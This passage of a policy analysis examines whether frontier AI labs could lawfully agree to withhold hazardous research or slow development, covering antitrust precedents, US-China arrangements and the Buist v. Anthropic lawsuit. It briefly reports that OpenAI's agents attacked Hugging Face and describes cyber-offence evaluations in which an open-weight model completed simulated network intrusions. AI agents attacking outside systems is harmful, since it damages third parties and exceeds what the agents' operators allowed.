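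A joint limit on publishing would be harder to negotiate than the military promise. Bessent said that promise had nothing to do with competition, while a publication limit does. American labs already say little about their methods, so a joint limit would mostly require Chinese labs to give up the benefits of openness. They would presumably want advanced chips in return, but the Commerce Department tightened China's access to those chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent also described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing could reasonably see an American request for joint secrecy as a way to protect that lead.

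A narrower arrangement seems more plausible. Both governments would suffer if a criminal group learned to train a model that shuts down hospitals or designs a pathogen. They could agree on a short list of such hazards, ask their own labs to withhold methods that fall under it, and use the incident channel when a method leaks. Verification would matter less, since both sides can see a published paper and neither has much to gain from helping criminals. Each government would still worry that the other was using the withheld methods itself. Warning the other side about a specific method would also reveal that the method works, so they might have to agree on the categories before either has a method to hide.

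### A restriction on American labs only

If China stays out, the US government could restrict American labs alone. How much this achieves depends on who else knows the method and how willing they are to publish it. In the earlier example, five labs each had a 10% chance of publishing a hazardous method. The table compares what happens with and without a fully effective American ban if all five are American, using invented probabilities for three Chinese labs.

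| Who knows the method | Chance that someone publishes, no restriction | Chance with all American labs silent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the five American labs | 41% | 0% |
| Also three Chinese labs, each with a 10% chance | 57% | 27% |
| Also three Chinese labs, each with a 50% chance | 93% | 88% |

The ban works best while the method is new and only American labs know it. It does very little once several labs that usually publish have found it too. Chinese open-weight models generally trail the frontier by months rather than years, so a permanent American restriction would have little effect for most of the time it was in force.

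In the meantime, closed labs still have a lead to protect. The British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do, not what ordinary customers could get from them.

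If American labs stopped publishing the methods behind that gap, they might delay attackers who rely on open models. But K3, which sometimes completes a simulated break-in by itself, has already been released, and Moonshot will probably improve on it whether or not American labs publish anything.

A restriction on American labs alone could also strengthen their Chinese competitors. After the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, Woodward and Rogoyski advised smaller countries to hedge by using open-weight models, which Chinese companies now lead in producing. If American research became harder to obtain too, foreign universities and companies would have another reason to build on Chinese tools. Restricting only a short list of hazardous methods, each until a set date, would give them much less reason to switch than a general ban on publishing frontier research.

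## Would an agreement not to publish break antitrust law?

An agreement among frontier labs to withhold a short list of hazardous methods would probably be legal in the United States if outsiders could see what kinds of method were on the list and why. An agreement to publish nothing about how they train models would be much riskier. No court seems to have ruled on competitors who agreed to withhold scientific papers, so both judgements rest on cases about dentists, engineers and cars.

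### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because most business contracts restrain trade in some way. A baker who promises all her bread to one café, for example, can't sell it to another. Anyone who sues under Section 1 has to show that at least two separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably harms competition.

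The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all act against such agreements. A customer who wins collects three times the damages. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison for individuals, though prosecutors mostly pursue price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets.

A friendly administration gives a lab little protection, because many other plaintiffs could sue. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal decisions about whom to sue. Informal approval from officials doesn't help much either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that they would not have been immune even if officials had known of the scheme and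 tacitly approved it. So the White House Accord, which is voluntary, probably wouldn't protect labs that agreed among themselves to stop publishing. A law requiring them to stop would protect them, because obeying a legal duty isn't a conspiracy.

### Closing alone and closing in parallel

A lab that decides on its own to stop publishing has made no agreement with anyone, so section 1 doesn't apply. Section 2 of the Act restricts companies that monopolise a market, but even a dominant company can usually keep its research to itself. In *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), a smaller competitor complained that Kodak had launched a new camera and film without warning its rivals. A federal appeals court held that Kodak had no duty to disclose its innovations in advance.

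Parallel restriction is lawful for the same reason. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that the regional phone companies all stayed out of one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory and the customers hadn't alleged facts that pointed to an agreement.

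By that standard, the labs' similar scores on the transparency index prove very little, since each lab had its own reasons to keep quiet.

An agreement doesn't have to be written down, however, and the parties don't even have to speak to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. It asked them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum price and stop showing two films for one ticket. The distributors made mostly matching concessions, and there was no direct evidence that they had discussed the letter. The Supreme Court still inferred an agreement, because each distributor knew the others had received the same proposal, and going along with it made sense only if the others did too. If a lab executive publicly called for everyone to stop publishing and rival labs then stopped, a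 court could infer an agreement in a similar way.

Lawyers call the extra evidence that turns parallel conduct into an agreement "plus factors". The most telling is usually that a company did something that would have been against its interest unless its rivals did the same. A lab near the front protects its lead by withholding a valuable method, so its silence can be explained without an agreement. But a lab that is well behind can gain by publishing, as in Mladenovic and colleagues' model. If such a lab stopped publishing in the same month as the leaders, just after meeting them, investigators would have good reason to ask why. They would also look for labs that checked one another's papers for breaches or complained when somebody published. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum wouldn't be enough on its own, since competitors often meet at trade bodies.

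The FTC can also act against an offer to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to describe the terms on which he would end a price war with the company's only rival. A lab that said "we'll stop publishing training methods if the others do" would be making a similar offer, though the FTC seems less likely to pursue an offer about a dangerous method than one about prices.

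### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court has to decide how closely to examine it. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, meaning they don't ask whether the companies had a good reason. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason. As the Supreme Court described it in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful agreement would have given the same benefit. These cases are expensive for plaintiffs, who usually lose. Courts sometimes take a shortcut, called a "quick look", when anyone with a basic grasp of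 economics could see that an agreement harms customers.

An agreement to slow development might well count as a limit on output, because it restricts what competitors make. Felstead thinks a formal agreement to pause risks per se condemnation for that reason. The law firm Holland & Knight makes the same point about agreements on pacing, and suggests courts would react very differently if labs agreed to invest jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

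Withholding papers is different because labs don't sell them, and a lab that withholds one can still release as many models as it likes. It may also invest more in research if its rivals can't copy the results. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes. The rule of reason therefore seems the likelier test for most agreements not to publish, but a plaintiff could argue for the per se rule in at least two ways.

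The first concerns researchers. Stern found that scientists accept lower pay from firms that let them publish, so permission to publish is effectively part of their pay. If every leading lab agreed to forbid publishing, none would have to offer it to attract staff. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops short-term, interest-free credit. The Supreme Court treated this as price fixing, although they hadn't agreed on the price of beer. Researchers could argue that a ban on publishing likewise removes a benefit. The labs would reply that they were trying to prevent harm and that any effect on hiring was incidental.

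The second concerns newcomers. If five labs shared their withheld papers only with one another, a start-up could call this a group boycott, a joint refusal to supply a competitor. The Supreme Court has largely reserved per se treatment of boycotts for cases where the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Frontier training methods might be something they need. The start-up's argument would be much weaker if each lab kept its methods from everyone, including the other labs.

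Some proposals combine withheld research with a pause. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and publishes no related research. The other labs hear about the failure and do the same with similar models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* ranks several versions:

- If each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk.
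- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.
- If the labs sign a contract with one another, they run a considerable risk of per se condemnation.

Most of the antitrust risk comes from the pause, because labs that agreed only not to publish could still sell and improve their models.

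### The dentists who withheld X-rays

The closest American precedent on withheld information is *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted dentists to send X-rays with patients' claims, to avoid paying for unnecessarily expensive treatment. Some Indiana dentists formed a federation and agreed not to send them. The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. The FTC ordered the federation to stop, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order.

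The Court applied the rule of reason but didn't require a detailed study of the market. Under normal competition, some dentists would have sent X-rays to please the insurers, and the agreement prevented that. The Court held that competitors can break the law by jointly withholding information that customers want to use in judging whether a purchase is worth its cost, even without proof that prices rose.

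The dentists replied that insurers who saw only X-rays would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court found no evidence of this. It also rejected the underlying principle that customers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they wanted.

For AI labs, the legal risk depends heavily on what they withhold. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how often the model makes mistakes, so an agreement to suppress test results would look a lot like the dentists' agreement. The hospital has much less use for the training recipe, so agreeing to withhold recipes seems legally safer than agreeing to withhold evidence of how well the products work.

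Armstrong and colleagues' result that ignorance is safest creates a problem if taken literally, because labs that agreed to hide their benchmark scores would be withholding the information their customers care about most.

### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is harder for the labs to get around. The society's code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed buildings and bridges.

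The Supreme Court didn't decide whether this was true. It held that courts applying the rule of reason consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because so many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can kill people that the exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

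Most arguments for a pacing agreement conflict with this ruling because they rest on the claim that competition makes labs go too fast. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, although a judge might view a closely monitored pause more favorably, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the labs.

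The ruling is less of an obstacle to a narrow agreement about publication. Labs that agree to withhold a method for designing pathogens are claiming that the method is dangerous, and they can still compete on price, quality and speed. The dentists also claimed that information was dangerous, but they withheld it from their own customers, who wanted it for an ordinary purpose, whereas the labs would be worried about a criminal using the method to harm strangers. A judge could reasonably see this as a different argument, but might not.

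If the labs extended the agreement to ordinary training methods, they would need a different justification, such as Bostrom's argument that publication makes it harder for the leading lab to pause. That argument may be correct, but in court it amounts to saying that rivals should find it harder to catch up.

### The American carmakers and smog

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over equipment that reduces air pollution from cars. The companies had a joint research programme and shared their patents without charging one another. The government alleged that they had used the programme since 1953 to keep any company from getting ahead. A company gains nothing by being first if its competitors receive every invention too.

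The government also alleged that the companies had agreed on when to install the equipment and had agreed not to compete in publicising solutions. In 1964, according to the government, the companies told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the companies fitted exhaust controls to the 1966 models.

The companies settled in October 1969 without a trial and without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution equipment or to restrict publicity about their research on it. They also had to stop exchanging confidential applied research on the subject. Because the case settled, it isn't binding precedent, but it shows what the government may challenge when competitors work together on safety.

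The AI equivalent of smog equipment is a safety method. If the labs agreed not to publish a technique for preventing harmful behaviour until all of them were ready to use it, customers would get safer models later, and a lab that had made a breakthrough couldn't advertise it. This agreement would be much harder to defend than one to withhold a method for producing hazardous capabilities.

The ban on exchanging confidential research also makes it harder to imitate Breit's committee, which let a limited number of scientists read withheld papers. If the labs read one another's secret papers, each would have less reason to find something first. Independent reviewers could read the papers without creating this problem, as long as they didn't pass the contents on.

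### The European carmakers and their exhaust tanks

European Union law has a similar rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which applies to American labs if their agreements affect the European market. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on technical development as an example. It also covers "concerted practices", where companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

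In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for an arrangement with Daimler, which paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. All three made diesel cars that clean their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, so the size of the AdBlue tank affects how much pollution a car can remove before the driver has to refill it. Between 2009 and 2014 their engineers met regularly and agreed on tank sizes and on how far cars should go between refills. Each company knew that the others wouldn't try to clean better than the law required, although they had the technology.

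This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel that restricted only technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing, so it reduced the companies' fines. It also wrote to them about the parts of their cooperation that raised no concerns, including standardising the AdBlue filler neck and jointly developing software to control AdBlue dosing.

Labs could easily make the same mistake with disclosure. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set minimum requirements for what developers must disclose. If the leading labs agreed that none of them would disclose more, they would be repeating the carmakers' agreement not to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Any lab can decide on its own to disclose only the minimum, but it shouldn't promise its rivals that it will.

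According to the French technology site Clubic, Notre Dame law professor Roger Alford has similarly warned that a collective agreement on AI safety measures could lead to accusations of quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. Alford is a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division.

European law leaves more room for a defence. The labs could try to show that their agreement promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. An agreement not to publish a short list of hazardous methods might meet these conditions, but a ban on publishing any training method almost certainly wouldn't.

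### How the labs could defend an agreement

American courts often accept a restriction that two companies need in order to do something useful together, which lawyers call an ancillary restraint. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to test each other's unreleased models. Neither would allow it if the other could immediately publish everything it learned, so they might agree to say nothing until both had fixed the problems. This agreement makes the testing possible and ends when it is no longer needed. A promise not to publish any research for five years wouldn't be an ancillary restraint, because they could test each other's models without it.

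John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, told Clubic that the labs had limited their options by the way they talked about slowing down. He thought they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. The same advice applies to an agreement not to publish, although a judge would look at what the labs did as well as how they described it.

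Standard-setting is another defence. Competitors often agree on technical standards, such as the size of a plug, and courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason because customers benefit. Courts are less tolerant when companies with a commercial interest control the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld the antitrust case against the steel companies, even though they had followed the association's rules and plastic pipe might have been a fire hazard.

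A panel of leading labs that decided which research was too dangerous to publish would raise the same suspicion, especially if it mostly objected to papers by start-ups and universities. Independent reviewers and open participation would reduce this risk.

A bold defence is that preventing a catastrophe helps competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued that an agreement that prevents a catastrophic risk increases output, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects it. For example, suppose the AI industry produces 100 units of value a year, and withholding one hazardous method would reduce that by 2 units because others couldn't build on the work. If publishing the method created a 5% chance of an attack that shut the industry down for a year, average output would be 95 units with publication and 98 without it. Withholding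 would give higher average output whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 2%.

This argument rests on the agreement's effect on output, so it avoids the engineers' mistake of claiming that competition is bad. But courts usually look for benefits in the same market as the harm. If the attack would shut down hospitals and leave the AI industry untouched, a judge might not count the benefit of preventing it. The labs would also struggle to prove how likely such an attack is, because there are no statistics on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Their best evidence might be the method itself, which they could show a judge only under seal.

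### Four cases, from safest to riskiest

The table applies these precedents to four things labs might do. The rankings are a judgement based on American law, and the details of a real agreement could change them.

| What the labs do | Is there an agreement between competitors? | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab closes alone | No | Section 1 doesn't apply | Very low |
| Labs privately share vulnerabilities | Yes, to share information | Rule of reason | Low |
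| Labs adopt a narrow, open standard against publishing a defined hazard | Yes, to withhold some research | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
| Labs agree to publish no training methods | Yes, to withhold most valuable research | Rule of reason, with some chance of per se treatment | High |

A lab that restricts publication alone is safe under antitrust law as long as it made the decision independently. It should have documents that explain the decision without reference to any rival's promises. It can read rivals' public statements, but it shouldn't ask them privately whether they plan to restrict publication too.

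**Labs privately share vulnerabilities.** Sharing a jailbreak lets each lab protect its users and leaves the labs free to compete on everything else, so customers mostly gain. The antitrust risk rises if the labs also discuss prices, release dates or research plans. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also covers capabilities of concern, and a lab that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's abilities reveals something about a future product. An intermediary could reduce the risk by describing the danger without giving the model's name or launch date. The labs also shouldn't promise to keep a flaw secret forever, because customers deciding whether to buy a model would want to know about it.

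**Labs adopt a narrow, open standard.** This is riskier than sharing vulnerabilities because the labs would be agreeing to withhold something. They would have a good argument that no less harmful agreement would do, since the list of what to withhold would be short and each entry would expire. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard normally raises no antitrust concerns if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can use it on fair terms.

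But a voluntary standard gives weak protection against the unilateralist's curse. Felstead notices the same problem with a pause. The commitments, checks and penalties that make an agreement work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that it exists. A lab that wanted an enforceable standard would have to accept more legal risk or persuade a government to impose one.

If labs agreed to publish no training methods, a plaintiff could argue that start-ups and universities would lose a source of ideas, and that researchers would lose the chance to choose an employer that let them publish. The labs would probably say that the agreement prevented misuse, but most training methods aren't hazardous, and the plaintiff could point to the narrow standard as a less harmful alternative. The labs would also profit from the agreement, which would make a court more sceptical of their motives.

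The labs might still win. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already disclose very little about how they train models, so a plaintiff might struggle to show that the agreement changed anything. But that is also a reason not to sign it, because labs that would withhold their training methods anyway would gain little from promising each other to do so, and the promise could expose them to years of litigation. According to Clubic, an investigation of this kind can involve millions of pages of documents, testimony from executives and the devices of several hundred employees, even if the government finds no wrongdoing.

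An agreement to slow development would probably be riskier than any of these four, because it restricts the products themselves.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit about coordination among frontier labs concerns slowing development, and its central claims are not about withholding research. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

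The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They say an agreed slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Most of their evidence comes from a few days in September:

- On 12 September Amodei published the essay in which he called for the industry to coordinate its pace. He said the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations.
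- On the same day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals.
- Two days later, by Stan's account, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law.
- The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

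The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they meant to go ahead. They also note that no waiver exists and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

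The July statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs than it looks. If each lab would lose by slowing alone, a simultaneous slowdown is the kind of conduct that makes courts suspect an agreement. *Interstate Circuit* also helps the plaintiffs, because it shows that competitors can accept a proposal by acting on it. Lehane's remark is probably their best evidence, since it suggests that the companies were talking privately as well as posting in public.

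The case has several weak points. The plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Agreeing in public that the industry should slow down isn't the same as promising a competitor to do it, and the reported statements don't include a speed limit, a date or a penalty. The part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic adopted at once, bringing outside evaluators into the company, doesn't require coordination with competitors, as Holland & Knight points out. Amodei had also said that some forms of coordination would need government support, which the companies can cite as evidence that they hadn't agreed to them yet.

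The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions worse. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so it had its own reason to slow down before Amodei's essay appeared. Damages would also be hard to estimate because nobody knows how good ChatGPT would have been without the essay.

The plaintiffs have tried to keep their claim narrow. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. This is sensible, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and competitors can generally lobby together without breaking antitrust law. The companies can therefore win if they convince the court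 that they were mainly campaigning for new rules. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' reply that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. That argument closely follows the reasoning in the engineers' case.

If the same executives had agreed online to stop publishing hazardous methods, a plaintiff could have used almost the same evidence to prove an agreement. Harm would have been harder to prove, because a Claude subscriber doesn't lose much when Anthropic withholds a paper. A start-up or a researcher would be a more natural plaintiff.

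By late October, SpaceXAI was asking to be separated from the other defendants and invoking arbitration, which would move its dispute out of court, as Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused to separate it, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November. That decision did not settle whether the four companies had an agreement. The suit was still a proposed class action at that point, so the four subscribers didn't yet have the court's permission to sue on behalf of everyone else.

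## Should AI companies get an antitrust exemption?

The debate over antitrust relief for AI companies grew quickly after 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay about slowing development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei proposed that every frontier lab admit outside evaluators, that labs in democratic countries coordinate with one another, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The antitrust problem comes from the coordination among labs.

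### What Amodei asked for

Amodei wants the labs to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In Holland & Knight's example, if a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before developing or deploying it further. The labs could also agree to limit their training compute, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

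Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult, and a footnote named two forms of help, government mediation and waivers of antitrust restrictions. With mediation, officials would bring the labs together and oversee their talks, but a customer could still sue. A waiver would release the labs from liability. Amodei also thought regulating all American frontier labs would work best because it would cover companies that refused to cooperate, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

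None of these limits applies to research papers. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supported publishing safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. He also proposed five principles for legislation. According to a hostile commentary in Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), under these principles labs would give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it, and testers would try to break through the protections around model weights and algorithmic secrets. That would encourage labs to protect their methods from theft, but it wouldn't stop a lab from publishing them.

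According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the September essay within hours. The differences matter because a waiver has to specify what it permits. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Neither Miller nor Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the supporters. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

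The idea already had support inside the labs. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the July petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

### Why uncertainty alone might deter labs

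The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead made the most detailed case for relief in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, months before Amodei's essay. He thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work if anyone sued. But he argues that a lab can't be sure of this in advance, and that fear of a long and expensive case may be enough to deter it. The public would then lose benefits such as shared reports of near misses, common safety tests, and pooled computing power that smaller labs could use for testing.

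An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a joint safety test is worth $10 million to a lab. Its lawyers see a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $30 million to defend, and a 2% chance of losing. If the court found that customers had lost $200 million, the lab would owe three times as much, or $600 million. The expected cost is $3 million for the defence plus $12 million in damages, which is more than the test is worth, so the lab declines. If plaintiffs could recover only their actual losses, the expected cost would fall to $7 million and the lab would take part.

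Legal risk deters safety work especially easily because much of the benefit goes to the public, and a lab doesn't count that benefit when it weighs the risk. Labs that agreed to withhold valuable training methods would each gain a longer lead over outsiders, so they would have a commercial reason to accept some legal risk. Felstead's argument therefore supports relief for sharing safety findings more than relief for withholding capability methods.

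The evidence that antitrust uncertainty deters labs from cooperating is mixed. Companies cooperating against copying were reportedly unsure how much they could legally share. But the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement without special protection, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead hopes that legal relief would let such tests go beyond publicly released models, though the companies may also have had commercial reasons not to share unreleased ones.

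### Moats

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is suspicious of the request because the companies also want regulation. Mondaq quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business, a moat is something that protects a company from competitors.

Regulation can protect large companies because compliance often costs about the same for companies of any size. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this argument about the audits that Amodei proposes. An exemption could add to this advantage by letting the large companies agree on standards that suit them.

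Critics also question whether the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative points out that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The same doubt would apply to any panel that reviewed papers for hazards, since a panel with ties to one lab might be stricter with the others.

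Supporters of relief can answer part of this objection. A law can exempt small developers, as California's does by setting thresholds for revenue and computing power. An antitrust exemption can also leave officials able to intervene. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, which Felstead supports, to protect labs that exchange information about frontier risks. The institute also proposes to let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Labs would then have less to fear from private damages claims, and officials could still act if labs used the exchange to shut out rivals. This safeguard would work only if officials were willing to use the power.

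### Cartels

David Sacks, who chairs a council of technology advisers to Trump, told the companies to slow down without asking anyone. In a post of 13 September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that they should "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have room to slow down because they have a duopoly at the frontier and claim that their lead is widening. He also argued that they have selfish reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to product-liability claims and because customers want predictable models.

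Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks recommended, delaying the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks without a waiver. But it released two new frontier models the same month, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, so the delay doesn't show how much a lab would be willing to slow down on its own.

The signatories of the July petition would reply that no lab can step back alone. Sacks's own advice also raises the legal problem he dismisses. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies "to agree not to build it". An agreement between the two leading competitors to limit their products is what section 1 of the Sherman Act is most likely to prohibit. The companies would not need an exemption to slow down independently, but neither could count on the other to do the same.

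His argument works better for withholding research, because a lab can do that alone without falling behind or needing an antitrust waiver. The exception is a hazardous method that several labs have discovered.

### Is existing law enough?

Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the FTC and the Justice Department under the previous administration, also oppose an exemption, though their reasons have less to do with the companies' motives. Khan argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products, and that AI companies aren't exempt from them. Kanter said that AI firms don't have to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

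Felstead and Kanter mostly agree about the law but disagree about whether labs can rely on it. Mondaq warns that private plaintiffs may sue whatever officials think. *Buist v. Anthropic* shows how quickly they can do so, but that case is about slowing development. It isn't good evidence that labs would be sued for exchanging jailbreaks, which the Frontier Model Forum's members had been doing for well over a year.

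Other antitrust specialists tend to reject a formal exemption but want guidance from the agencies. This was the view of most experts who answered the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber gives no tally, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a poll. One contributor said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

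The same contributor doubted that agencies may excuse a loss of competition because it makes people safer, given the Supreme Court's decision against the engineers who had restricted discussion of fees. This seems to limit what guidance can do. Officials can explain that exchanging threat data doesn't harm competition, and they may persuade courts. But if an agreement reduces competition for the sake of safety, officials' promise not to sue doesn't change what a court may consider. Only a statute could protect companies from every kind of plaintiff.

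### Who joint secrecy would shut out

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies and some lawmakers worry a waiver would strengthen the largest AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. These critics are discussing a slowdown, but the charge that incumbents would benefit seems to fit joint secrecy better than it fits a slowdown.

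If only the leading labs slow down, other labs can catch up. Townhall puts Meta's open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a three-month pause by the leaders might close most of that gap. The leaders would gain an advantage over other labs only if the limits also applied to those labs or if compliance was expensive.

If the leading labs instead agreed to withhold research, they could keep developing AI at full speed while outsiders had less to learn from. University researchers would probably suffer most, and developers of open-weight models would have to find more methods themselves. A start-up would struggle to tell whether the labs had withheld a method because it was dangerous or because it was valuable.

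Frontier companies already disclose little about training, so the labs could reply that outsiders wouldn't lose much. But an agreement would also prevent the labs from disclosing more later. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, a lab that falls behind gains a reason to open its research. A binding agreement would stop it from doing so, and outsiders would lose the publications of the company most likely to help them. An exemption would make this worse by removing the threat of a lawsuit that might have broken up the agreement.

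Withholding only a short list of hazardous methods avoids most of this harm. A university group loses little if it can't read a method for training a model to design pathogens, as long as someone outside the labs has checked that the method is what the labs say it is.

### What the existing instruments protect

Labs could already use several kinds of legal protection without a new exemption. Most of these cover sharing information, but few cover a promise not to publish it.

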